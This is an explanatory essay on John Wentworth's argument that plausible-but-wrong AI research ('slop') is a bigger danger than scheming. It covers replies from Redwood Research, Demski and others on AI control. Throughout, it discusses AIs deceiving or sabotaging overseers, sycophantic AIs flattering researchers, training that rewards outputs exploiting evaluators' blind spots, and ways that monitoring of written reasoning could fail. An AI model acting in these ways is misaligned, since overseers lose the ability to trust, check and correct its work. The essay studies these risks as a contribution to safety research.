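# John Wentworth's "slop" argument against relying on AI-generated alignment research

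## Wentworth's argument that slop is a greater danger than scheming

On 21 January 2025 John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, published *The Case Against AI Control Research* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety. He argued that AI is most likely to lead to human catastrophe through bad research. In his scenario, a company builds an AI that can do science and asks it how to make far stronger AI safe. The AI gives an answer that looks right but is wrong, and the company acts on it. This can happen without the AI or anyone else lying. Wentworth was criticising AI control research, which is built around the worry that the AI would be lying.

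Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Alignment can fail through scheming, in which the AI deliberately deceives or subverts its overseers to pursue its own goals. AI control is a family of safety measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the AI is misaligned and trying to get around them. For instance, people and weaker but more trusted AIs can watch over the work of a stronger one. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group in California, proposed the approach, and its researchers hold that laboratories could meet their standard of control for early systems without any fundamental breakthrough. The idea found keen supporters. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* gives a naive guess that the best split of researchers between alignment and control is close to half and half, and that any alignment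 researcher reading it has about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching.

"Slop" is a looser term that ordinarily means low-quality, mass-produced AI content, such as text with made-up facts or images of hands with six fingers. Wentworth uses it for output that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't, whether or not the AI intended to deceive. Flaws in a research proposal can be harder to spot than a sixth finger, and even an expert may miss them.

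Early transformative AI has roughly human ability and can greatly speed up research, but it falls well short of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. Wentworth builds his argument on a model with only these two stages of development. He says the model is oversimplified, and he relaxes it later.

### The premises

Wentworth does not number his premises, but they come to this:

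1. Most of the risk comes from AI stronger than the first transformative systems. Superintelligence will, by default, kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves certain technical problems, and at present nobody knows how.
2. The first transformative systems therefore matter mainly for whether they solve those problems.
3. What they produce on those problems will, by default, be slop.
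4. People will struggle to catch it, because the decisive test of a method for aligning a superintelligence is to build one, and a failed test could be fatal.
5. So a laboratory comes to believe that it has a solution, and scales up.
6. Control research deals only with deliberate subversion, and only in early systems. It therefore addresses a small share of the risk.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, had described scheming as the main plausible source of catastrophic risk from the first AIs that are either extremely useful or substantially misaligned. Wentworth quotes this claim and does not really dispute it, but he objects to its focus on "the first AIs". He argues that if those systems were never going to be what kills people, scheming could be the main source of catastrophic risk from them and still be a fairly minor danger overall.

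Wentworth considers scheming a fairly minor danger, but not a negligible one. In a footnote, he says many researchers put the probability of doom between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think an early AI is to scheme and get away with it. He calls that range sensible for that event, but adds that most of the danger lies elsewhere.

This concession matters more than it first appears. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe were 25%. If successful scheming ends in catastrophe, a 20% chance of successful early scheming would make up most of that risk, and control researchers would be working on the right thing. Scheming is a small share of the risk only if the total is very large or the true figure is near the bottom of the range. With a total of 90%, a scheming risk of 2% is one forty-fifth of the total, while a scheming risk of 20% is more than a fifth. The argument therefore depends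 heavily on the first premise. Someone moderately hopeful about superintelligence could accept everything Wentworth says about slop and still think control deserves a lot of attention.

Wentworth says little in the essay about why scheming should be the lesser problem. In the discussion below it, he lists several possible reasons and relies on all of them together. The critical AIs may arrive before there are huge numbers of systems as able as the best human scientists. Very basic checks, such as reading the AI's written reasoning, may still work well enough at that level. Such AIs may not scheme by default, or they may scheme and fail because they do not fully cooperate with one another. Or the future may be strange enough that this whole picture is wrong. He also argues that if slop and scheming both stayed at about their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger barrier to using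 AIs for alignment. That seems a fair description of early 2025, but it gives no reason to expect the balance between the two problems to stay the same as AIs improve.

### The failure story

Wentworth describes what he calls the median way in which everyone dies, a scenario he says basically extrapolates from how the major laboratories behave now. A laboratory builds an early transformative AI and notices that it can dramatically accelerate research. The alignment team uses it to work on aligning superintelligence, but it produces slop. The slop looks fine at first glance, and no safe experiment would expose its flaws. The team is also poorly placed to judge the work, because its members have focused on aligning near-term AI and, in Wentworth's words, have "no idea what they're doing" when it comes to superintelligence. The laboratory therefore implements the non-solution and lets its AI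 keep improving itself, and if anyone notices the mistake, it is too late to fix it.

Wentworth gives seven variants, some of them more telling than the main version. In one, the AI is sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell people what they want to hear. It comes up with clever arguments that the alignment team's favourite ideas will work, and the team believes them. No one asked for flattery, and each argument may look like honest analysis.

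In another variant, researchers take the obvious precaution of asking the AI to attack its own proposal or to prove that the proposal will work. The AI returns arguments that satisfy them but contain subtle, lethal loopholes. Wentworth reasons that, among all the texts the AI could produce, arguments that sound good to these particular people are much easier to find than a real solution to the problem. A search that stops when the researchers are satisfied will therefore usually stop too early. Asking for more arguments does not help much if the same people decide when the arguments are good enough.

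In the variant most directly relevant to control, somebody probes the early AI with clever tools and concludes that it is not scheming. Even if that conclusion is true, the AI's research may still be wrong, just as an honest scientist's theory may be. If the laboratory takes the finding to mean that the AI is trustworthy in general, the tools' success could even make the bad outcome more likely.

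A company may also implement good research badly. Large organisations are hard to steer and pass information along poorly, so the company may build a dumbed-down version of the alignment team's solution that no longer works. In two further variants, the AI's research hardly matters because the company never asks for help with aligning superintelligence, or because its leaders want the alignment team only for appearances.

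Wentworth's account is a story, and he does not assign separate probabilities to its branches. It does establish that there are many ways to fail without a scheming AI, and that a perfect detector of scheming would not prevent any of them.

### Testing on weaker systems first

One possible way around the fourth premise is to experiment on weaker AI and apply the lessons to stronger AI. Control research could also help in this way if methods that stop an early AI from scheming worked on a superintelligence. Wentworth replies that control researchers mostly do not expect their methods to carry over, and commonly say so. He also makes a much broader claim about most current work on aligning language models, which he doubts will still apply after even fairly minor changes in how AI works.

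Wentworth's example starts from o1, the OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. He supposes that stronger AI comes simply from scaling up this reasoning by several orders of magnitude. The reasoning would then grow from a page or two to something like the written record of an entire simulated society, and no human could review any significant fraction of it. Spot checks would help little because each passage depends so much on its context, and producing an accurate summary would be a serious research problem in itself.

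A search for deceptive passages would also be unreliable, because in a record that large, some part of the society is probably discussing deception even if the system as a whole is well aligned. Wentworth compares this to a charity that generates a lot of internal discussion about reducing poverty but often has quite different effects. In a big enough system, what the parts say is a poor guide to what the whole does. Reading the reasoning for bad intentions works well on o1, but on a descendant with the same basic design, it could flag an aligned system or miss a misaligned one.

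The example shows that testing a method on the previous model can be weak evidence when scale alone changes what the test measures. It is only one example, chosen to make the point, so it does not show that most methods would break.

Wentworth also does not think that adding stages to the model helps. If there are many generations of AI between the first transformative one and superintelligence, the generation just before superintelligence still has to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The generation before that has to keep its successor from killing people and also get it to really solve the problem. Every earlier generation has the same two tasks, as do the humans who build the first one. Smaller steps might help by making each successor easier to judge, but preventing a disaster at each step would still not be enough.

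### Why a capable AI would produce slop

The third premise sounds odd, because it is unclear why an AI good enough to do alignment research would hand over bad research. One commenter objected that an AI at least as skilled as the commenter would surely be aware that it was producing slop. A person might write slop for somebody who paid by the word and shredded the pages unread, but would know they were doing it.

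Wentworth thinks this is false, and his explanation begins with how language models learn. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text. Suppose a model is strong enough that some prompt would make it write the same research the commenter would write. With a different prompt, it will write what a lot of not very competent people would write, because that is the most likely continuation of the text. Imitating a mediocre researcher does not require thinking about what a better one would have said, so the model's ability to do good work can go unused.

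Then comes reinforcement learning, in which evaluators score the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Where evaluators can check an answer, this works well. Where they cannot, they fall back on judgement, and their judgement has predictable biases. An answer that plays to those biases can outscore an answer that is correct, so over many rounds the training actively selects for answers that play to them. It matters here that the biases are systematic. If evaluators only made random mistakes, the mistakes would tend to cancel out, and correct answers would still come out ahead on average. A blind spot that all the evaluators share does not cancel. (Why people have such blind spots about work they do not understand is something Wentworth had written about before.)

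The commenter also asked how many of these failures would still occur if the AI knew about them and actively tried to prevent them. Wentworth agrees that trying is what matters, but sees no reason to expect the AI to try. He argues that training pushes a model towards lower perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text), higher reward, and perhaps a policy that compresses well, and that guarding against slop would improve none of these. This is a claim about what training does by default. A developer could reward the AI for trying to prevent the failures, but somebody would then have to judge whether it had really tried, on work that nobody can evaluate.

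### Would success in physics prove the AI's competence?

Another commenter suggested that the laboratories would soon find out whether their AIs could produce more than slop, because they would also be using them on problems where people can check the answers. Once an AI was elegantly solving long-standing puzzles in physics or biology, and making surprising predictions that came true, everyone would know that it could.

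Wentworth expects the same AIs to produce verifiable breakthroughs in other fields and slop in alignment. Problems that are hard to check differ systematically from problems that are easy to check, he says, so nobody should be very surprised if skill doesn't carry over from one to the other. The pressure from biased evaluators also applies only to problems that are hard to check. He thought the pattern was already visible in early 2025, when AIs did their most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions and produced more slop the harder their output was to verify.

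The pattern alone could mean only that AIs had more useful practice on checkable problems. But weak practice would produce poor work that often *looks* poor, and Wentworth's argument depends on poor work that looks good. Abram Demski, another alignment theorist, gives some evidence of such work in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), a response to Wentworth. When he asked language models to prove things for his own research, their proofs reached the conclusion but, on close reading, assumed it in one of the steps. He would have expected many valid steps and a failure to reach the conclusion. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him, and he took longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1.

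This is one person's experience with models that their makers have long since replaced. It also comes from mathematics, which is supposed to be the easy case. Demski can ask for a version of the proof that a computer can check, and count it as a failure if the model cannot supply one. There is no equivalent check for a proposal to align superintelligence. Demski describes AI ability as a landscape with cliffs, where performance drops from excellent to useless over a short distance. People see that the AI is competent on everything they can easily test, and assume it is competent on the rest. If he is right, the breakthroughs in physics are part of the danger, because they persuade the laboratory to trust the AI's other work.

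Wentworth's reply shows only that success in physics would not settle whether skill will transfer. He also qualifies his own forecast. His median guess was that strong AI was about one major design change away, on the scale of the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), and he thought it made much less sense to extrapolate from present AIs across such a change. His forecast is meant for people who expect language models to become strong AI without one.

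### If the AI produces slop, how does it improve itself?

The sharpest objection came from a commenter on Demski's essay. In Wentworth's story, the laboratory accepts a bogus safety plan and then increases the AI's self-improvement. The commenter asked why an AI that produces slop would have better ideas for improving itself than for safety, since both should sound good and fail. On this view, an AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well, so it would not take over the world.

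Demski answers that people can quickly test an improvement for its immediate effects. An AI can propose a hundred changes to its own training, most of them worthless, and the laboratory can try them all and keep the ones that work, so slop does little harm there. The AI can also train on those results, which makes it less sloppy about short-term effects. Long-term effects get no such feedback, and the changes that cause trouble are the ones that seem to work at first. Demski deliberately distinguishes between short-term and long-term effects, which he thinks is more accurate than saying that AIs will be good at capabilities and bad at alignment, although most of what matters about aligning a superintelligence is long-term.

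I find no gap in that answer as far as it goes, and the commenter held a similar view, that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, partly because the latter allows trial and error. But the commenter used this to argue that slop is irrelevant. In the commenter's view, the early AIs will fail to solve alignment in time, and people will build superintelligence anyway, whether those AIs produce convincing nonsense or answer "I don't know".

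Demski grants that his position depends heavily on the assumption that an honest "I don't know" is much better than convincing slop. That assumption holds only if the people in charge would listen to the honest answer.

Two of Wentworth's own variants, one in which the company never asks and one in which it wants only the appearance of safety, support the commenter's point, because slop doesn't cause the failure in either. His conclusion about control still holds, since a laboratory that proceeds without a solution is not a problem of scheming either. But these cases weaken the idea that slop in particular is the thing to fight.

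Demski does want to fight slop, and he proposes doing so by making AIs more "coherent". By this he means, among other things, that an AI should use what it knows in one context in every other, put valid reasoning ahead of reaching a desired answer, and recognise the limits of its knowledge. He hopes that logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to claims not yet proved, might supply some of the method. But such an AI would be better at everything, including the research that leads to superintelligence. One participant in the discussion, trying to reconstruct Demski's argument, imagined a trade in which abilities useful for safety arrive three days sooner and dangerous ones arrive one day sooner. Another put the ratio at one to one, arguing that a coherent and correct understanding of complex domains is exactly what AI still lacks on the way to superintelligence.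 Demski's case for going ahead anyway assumes that the leading laboratories are already racing, and that it would be better if they raced with AIs that made fewer mistakes.

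## Why people may fail to notice that research is wrong

Wentworth's scenario ends in disaster only if the people who receive the bad research fail to see that it is bad. Almost two years earlier, in the March 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he had argued that they would fail. The essay starts from the comedy sketch "The Expert", in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat page, at most two lines can be perpendicular to each other. When the expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, the client replies, "So in principle, this is possible."

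Wentworth thinks that when people delegate intellectual work they could not do themselves, they fail by default to notice that it is wrong. The expert may produce something that looks right to the client and hide the problems, which is presumably profitable. The expert and the client may each wrongly believe they have understood the other. Or a well-meaning expert may ignore the client's incoherent instructions, do what seems best, and guess wrongly about what the client wanted.

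People who ask an AI to solve alignment are its clients, and they may not notice when its work is wrong. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model outputs the text it predicts would follow that question on the internet. A colleague with tools for examining the model's internals confirms that it is only predicting text. Their boss concludes that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and that they can trust the answer, even though the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Wentworth guesses that this mistake would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who hope to outsource alignment, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler. The example fits the models of its time better than later ones, which developers train to answer questions and not just to continue text.

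Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because the client has already found a real expert. A client that ignorant is at least as likely to hire another ignorant person, or a knowledgeable one who is happy to keep quiet about problems. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham made a similar point about design, that a company without taste can't fix its ugly products by hiring a great designer because it can't tell which designers are great. With an AI, training and prompting take the place of hiring, and people who can't tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense can't reliably reward the expert writing.

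People usually fix bad work by seeing what goes wrong, but a client who thinks the work is fine sees nothing to fix. More rounds of feedback do not help, because the client would say that the work looks good. In many fields the failure would eventually become obvious and people could start again, but with a superintelligence they might not get the chance.

Wentworth considers better interfaces as a partial remedy. In a story he retells, pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Putting a little rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But that fix required knowing which mistake the pilots were making, and the designer of an interface for alignment research would need to know which mistakes its users will make. So he mainly advises the client to become more of an expert, specifically in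 aligning AI much smarter than people. He doubts that anyone will become a proper expert soon, since there are no such systems to test ideas on. He expects partial understanding to help, but does not estimate how much.

### People outsource intellectual work all the time

One reader objected that the same argument would imply that ordinary delegation fails. Most white-collar jobs consist of intellectual work delegated by someone else. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself, and the head of Boeing could not design an airliner, but the phones and planes work.

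Wentworth answered that when outsourcing works, the buyer usually could have done the job themselves, only wants to impress non-experts, or is buying something standard that takes little original thought, such as a simple will. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done any single piece of the work on the iPhone, and that Boeing's planes are probably far worse than they could be. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers, and the result was a mess.

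The remark about Boeing is a large concession. A plane that is far worse than it could be still flies, and Wentworth agrees that mild failures are more common than total ones. The objection therefore depends on whether a mediocre solution to alignment would be good enough, as a mediocre plane is. The uncle's app is also an unclear example of failing to notice bad work. Another reader pointed out that people can see that an app is slow and buggy without knowing how to code, and Wentworth replied that his uncle had seen it. His uncle's problem was that he couldn't pick a competent developer beforehand, or afford to keep trying until he found one.

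In a further reply, a reader argued that ignorance of the method does little harm when the result is plain to see. John F. Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to know whether astronauts had landed on the moon, so he could in principle have offered a prize for it. Louis XV had plenty of money but could not have bought a smallpox vaccine with a prize, because there was no standard method at the time for judging whether a medicine worked. The reader concluded that if nobody can check a solution to alignment, then nobody can trust one from a human either.

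Wentworth accepted most of this, but added that people can check more as they learn. His argument is therefore less specific to AI than it sounds, as human researchers can also write alignment research that looks right but is wrong.

### The disagreement with Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher known for schemes in which people delegate the work to AIs. In June 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth tried to trace most of their differences to one belief. His best guess was that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, meaning that people can usually check whether a solution is correct without much difficulty. If so, delegation is sound even in an extreme form that Christiano once proposed. In that scheme, a person does a little of a task and passes the rest to AIs, which pass on smaller pieces until each piece is trivial. But if verification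 is hard, each extra layer adds another client who can't reliably judge the work they get back.

Wentworth draws his evidence largely from objects in his house. He thinks that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or carpet, and researched it properly, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expects alignment research from AIs to also be bad in ways that people don't notice.

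Wentworth put approximately zero probability on Christiano being basically right about this. But he also gave a "significantly-nonzero" probability to people successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, although he does not expect that to work usually. Both can be true, for instance if the AI's work happens to be good even though nobody can reliably confirm it. He therefore treats unnoticed failure as the usual outcome but not a certain one.

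Several commenters who share some of Christiano's outlook said that Wentworth had misdescribed him. One noted that Christiano thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at a job. Another said that their claim was only that verifying work is *easier* than producing it. A person may miss many flaws in a fridge and still be much better off buying one than building one.

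Wentworth's answer was that one property can be enough, if people need it to survive and cannot verify it. As examples, he suggested whether an AI is deliberately deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its ideas of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations as ours do. This argument is better than the one about household goods because a superintelligence with a slightly wrong idea of what counts as a living person could be fatal, unlike a carpet with one hidden flaw.

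One commenter also doubted that the difficulty of verification should affect the decision to delegate. In the commenter's example, people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align AIs four times as smart. If they failed to align the AIs they have, more research by humans alone is unlikely to save them. If they succeeded, they will do better with the AIs' help. But this argument leaves out slop, which could persuade people to go ahead when they might have waited. The commenter had assumed that nobody can affect the pace of AI progress, which would rule out waiting.

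### The air conditioner test

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued in 2022, when Wentworth complained about a top-rated portable air conditioner with one hose. It blows indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it, and a second hose costing about $20 would largely prevent this. In *Preregistration*, Wentworth predicted that adding a cardboard second hose to his own unit would increase the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50%, and probably double it, while Christiano expected 33–43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* showed that both predictions were too high. The gap grew from 20.6°F to 22.7°F (10%) with the fan on low, and from 18.7°F to 22.2°F (19%) on high. However, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the unit off. Wentworth therefore compared the indoor temperatures with those in the unit-off test,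 and found that on high the unit cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. He had not preregistered this more favourable analysis, and he told readers to be suspicious of it. A reader pointed out that the weather had been cooler during the unit-off test, at 82°F rather than the earlier 85–88°F, and estimated that allowing for this cut the gain from the second hose to about 60% on high and 30% on low.

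The test is weak evidence about whether people notice problems. Wentworth said beforehand that he had cherry-picked the example, so a success could not count for much, although a failure would have counted against him. The temperature readings showed how much a second hose helps, but not whether buyers understood the difference or would have paid for it, and shops do sell two-hose units to people who want them. One reader added that the single-hose unit had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature, which is what people buy it for.

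The test illustrates how verification can go wrong. Wentworth published his plan for a simple measurement in advance and other people examined it, yet the test still mostly failed to measure what he wanted. He drew this lesson himself, and admitted to a slight concern that he was avoiding evidence against his own view. But he discovered the failure because he could turn the unit off and look at the thermometers.

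### Can a reviewer reject what he cannot follow?

People who claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one often cite NP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check.

Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, and he says most real problems fall outside it. To make choosing a fridge such a problem, he would need a precise test that only the best fridge by his own long-term values could pass. He has no idea how to write that test, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses exactly matches those values. If an AI gave him a proof that one fridge was best, he could not tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about his values. Work can be hard to check even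 in hindsight. If a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product and it fails, the worker who made one connector may never learn whether he did his job properly.

A commenter objected that NP is a category for formal mathematical problems, and that choosing a fridge isn't a formal problem, so the theory is irrelevant to it. The objection seems right, but Wentworth's practical point that more computing power does not help a person who can't say what the test should be still holds.

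Wentworth also gives a mathematical example where verification is harder than generation. Anybody can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. One commenter thought a pile of sand would have made the same point. Someone who has to make a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. If somebody else delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it takes very precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means. But the buyer can ask for a taller pile instead of checking, just as he can return a confusing program and ask for one that obviously stops.

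If AI research may be too complicated to judge, a good response is for the laboratory to refuse anything its reviewers do not understand, provided it is willing to wait for a clear solution. This helps less against slop. Wentworth's concern was work that somebody, or some training process, has optimised to get past the reviewer, and such work may fool the reviewer into thinking that it is easy to judge.

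The commenter answered that another person or AI could point out the trick, and that people can usually confirm a real flaw easily once somebody has shown it to them. He had looked at entries to a contest for code that hides malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth said that if there were flaws nobody could recognise even after an explanation, people would mostly not know about them. The commenter replied that if a critic claims to have found a security hole in software and nobody can follow the reasoning, the critic can prove it by attacking the system. A flaw in a plan to align a superintelligence could be proved this way only by letting the catastrophe happen.

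Another commenter pointed out that it may be easy to confirm a particular flaw, but that doesn't show whether others remain. An AI could keep finding real problems, and people could keep fixing them, without ever having grounds to trust the AI when it reported that none were left. Wentworth had remarked that hardly anybody would feel competent to review papers if the penalty for missing an error were death, and the commenter replied that nobody would then be competent to write them either.

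A later reviewer of the 2023 essay argued that if understanding an idea were no easier than inventing it, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and somebody who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing the relevant people than somebody with a wrong solution. The reviewer did not think we live in that world, and the amount people learn from one another suggests that we don't. But the reviewer was hopeful about outsourcing only if people moved one step at a time, thought for a long time about each proposal, and had strong safeguards against deception, which do not yet exist. A reckless laboratory could just as easily ignore these conditions, ask its AI for a plan, and follow it.

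### Why AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones

Science has progressed even though human researchers make plenty of mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research done by AIs may be less able to progress despite mistakes. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Like Wentworth, they ask what could go wrong even if the AIs aren't scheming.

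Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak, safe model reveals about a much stronger one. Scientists have often misjudged such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists were able to correct their mistake because they could keep testing. Bowkis and colleagues agree with Wentworth that alignment lacks safe tests of this kind.

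They give four reasons why AI errors could escape reviewers more often than human ones:

- Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- AIs may make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- A solution for superintelligence may depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow.
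- Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data and training process, so they are more likely than different human researchers to make the same mistakes.

They also expect AIs to produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry. These are reasons to expect a difference, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss comparable errors by people and by AIs. The sand-pile reply partly answers the third reason, because reviewers can reject an argument they don't understand, but it is much less effective against the other three.

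Comparing a model's answers with each other can miss mistakes they share. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and a researcher asks it everything twice and trusts the answers that match. If errors in the two runs are independent, both runs will be wrong on 4% of questions. If each question also has ten equally likely wrong answers, the runs will give the same wrong answer to only 0.4% of questions, so more than 99% of matching answers will be correct. But if all the errors come from one misconception that the model always has, both runs will give the same wrong answer to 20% of questions. The answers will then always match, so asking twice won't help the researcher find the errors.

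Real models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Repeating a question is good at catching random slips, but slop in Wentworth's sense comes largely from biases learned in training. Asking a different company's model helps only to the extent that it lacks the same bias.

The same problem can arise when every individual piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by an AI, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming. Together, the papers would be very reassuring if their evidence were independent, but if they all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory would undermine all ten. Each paper may state its own uncertainty correctly, and the mistake is to combine their evidence as though it were independent. People could make the links between papers easier to see by relying on a few key ones, but if an AI chooses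 them, people have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

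## How Redwood researchers and others answered

Buck Shlegeris replied in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He called the essay a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than about 20% of all AI safety research effort. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research was "quite robustly good" for reducing risk. He considered this common sense, and thought sceptics had to show why anyone should ignore scheming in early AIs.

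Wentworth had said only that scheming was a small share of the danger, not that anyone should ignore it, whereas Shlegeris was talking about shares of effort. A field could deserve a fifth of the researchers while addressing much less than a fifth of the risk, if progress in it came easily enough.

Shlegeris admitted that he had not justified a number in detail anywhere. He said that doing so would require forecasting how powerful AI will develop, including whether an escaped AI might force companies to build an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have held off building. In that case a superintelligence would do the killing, as in Wentworth's model, but an earlier AI's scheming would have caused the deaths.

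He also specified what control covers. Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent scheming AIs from causing sudden, concentrated catastrophes, because that problem is technically simpler. He counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control too, and hoped to work on it more, but he excluded getting it out of AIs that are not scheming. He was keen for people to work on that separately, because he thought it needed somewhat different techniques.

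Slop falls largely among the problems Shlegeris left out, because an honest AI can produce it. He did say that control would address some dangers that don't involve scheming, and that it would probably help with "moderately superintelligent" AIs. For example, limits on what an AI can do to a company's computers work regardless of its motives. But they don't guard against a mistaken safety proposal, because writing proposals is what the company asked the AI to do.

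About eight months later, Wentworth explained why he had never answered Shlegeris. He felt that Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and then said, in effect, that scheming still seemed important. But he admitted that he had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's view either. Wentworth expects scheming in early transformative AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. They identified this disagreement but did not pursue it. Wentworth had written the essay only because other people asked him to, and he added that he did not think every debate was worth having.

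### Would it matter if the AIs were scheming?

They came closest to having that debate in an exchange about AIs roughly as clever as the cleverest humans, which the commenters named after the mathematician John von Neumann. Shlegeris said Wentworth's position seemed to require that it didn't matter whether huge numbers of these AIs were scheming against people, "which seems crazy to me".

Wentworth replied with the reasons described earlier for treating scheming as the lesser problem. He argued that the situation probably won't arise when it matters, not that it would be harmless. But one item on his list slightly supports Shlegeris, because reading an AI's written reasoning to check for plotting is itself a simple form of control. If it works, laboratories may need little new control research, but someone would still have to read the reasoning.

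Shlegeris then pointed out that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AIs are also scheming. A scheming AI could deliberately make the mistakes that its reviewers are least likely to notice and put them where they do the most damage. Shlegeris asked whether Wentworth thought the AIs were unlikely to be scheming at that stage. Wentworth answered, "Yeah, basically," or that they were at least unlikely to be scheming enough, or well enough, for scheming to be the main issue.

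The dispute depends on how likely AIs are to scheme competently while doing the alignment research. Control leaves the main obstacle, slop, in place if such scheming is unlikely, but if it is likely, people can't fix slop without control, because the AIs will be working against the fix. Neither man estimated this probability. Wentworth's range of 2–20% is for scheming that succeeds, which also depends on how good the precautions are.

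Shlegeris was more confident about the precautions and expected control techniques to drastically cut the risk from von Neumann-level AIs. He suggested asking such an AI for its reasons and repeating the question in different words. Wentworth objected that an AI could give the same natural-looking wrong answer each time. Another participant doubted that today's techniques would work on large societies of these AIs, but thought people could limit how many they ran and what they used them for.

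A laboratory may need to deal with both scheming and slop. Bowkis and colleagues say that before moving to the next generation of AI, a laboratory has to estimate the chance that the new AI is not scheming. If that AI will also do alignment research, the laboratory must separately estimate the chance that people can assess its work well enough to judge the generation after it. A commenter on Wentworth's essay made a similar point, saying that control might be five to ten times less important than dealing with slop, but that people might still get no useful work from slightly superhuman AIs without solving both.

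### The arithmetic of two risks in a row

Another commenter liked Wentworth's two-stage model but wanted it to have numbers, so they supplied hypothetical ones. They assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe from early transformative AI, followed by a 99% risk from superintelligence. Humanity has to survive both, so its chance would be 90% of 1%, or 0.9%. The commenter supposed that an extra billion dollars for control would halve the first risk, and that an extra billion for alignment would cut the second by one percentage point.

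| Extra spending | First risk | Second risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |

This supports Wentworth's ranking by a wide margin, because the money for alignment adds eighteen times as much to the chance of survival as the money for control. The commenter thought it led to the opposite conclusion, but it only weakens the case against funding control. Control's gain of 0.05 percentage points is one chance in 2,000 of saving everybody. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, that is an expected four million lives for a billion dollars, or $250 each. The commenter therefore recommended spending billions on both.

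That recommendation makes sense if money is the only constraint and there is plenty of it. But Wentworth and Shlegeris were arguing about how to divide a limited research effort, and a person working on control is unavailable for other work. On these numbers, that person should work on alignment until progress there takes much more effort.

The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that progress costs about the same in both fields. In the commenter's model, a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving either phase. Doubling the odds does little in the first phase, where survival is already likely, but nearly doubles the chance of survival in the second. If a billion dollars of alignment research instead cut the risk in the second phase only from 99% to 98.94%, spending on either field would be about equally valuable. Somebody who thinks that control needs no fundamental breakthrough,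 and that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, could reasonably expect a reduction about that small.

The result also depends on the 99% figure. Suppose the second risk were 20%, and a billion dollars still doubled the odds of surviving whichever phase it was spent on. The chance of surviving both phases would be 72% without the money, about 76% if it went to control, and 80% if it went to alignment. Spending on alignment would still help more, but only about twice as much.

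The model also assumes that control has no effect on the second risk, which Shlegeris disputes. If control lowered the second risk from 99% to 98.9% by stopping AIs from sabotaging alignment research, the benefit of control would almost triple. Control could also raise the second risk by giving false reassurance, as in one of Wentworth's variants.

One participant worried that preventing small disasters with early AIs would also prevent the scare that might make people careful. Someone replied that the same would be true of alignment research, and that control might catch an AI trying to do something bad. A year after the essay appeared, another reader suggested that AIs between the two stages might produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous, and persuade people to slow down. The reader thought control would help a bit by allowing more experiments on deliberately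 misaligned models.

### Objections that apply to other research too

Another critic asked why Wentworth had singled out control. The critic argued that three of Wentworth's seven variants are failures of management, which no technical research will fix, and that the other four come from researchers fooling themselves, which would ruin any line of safety research.

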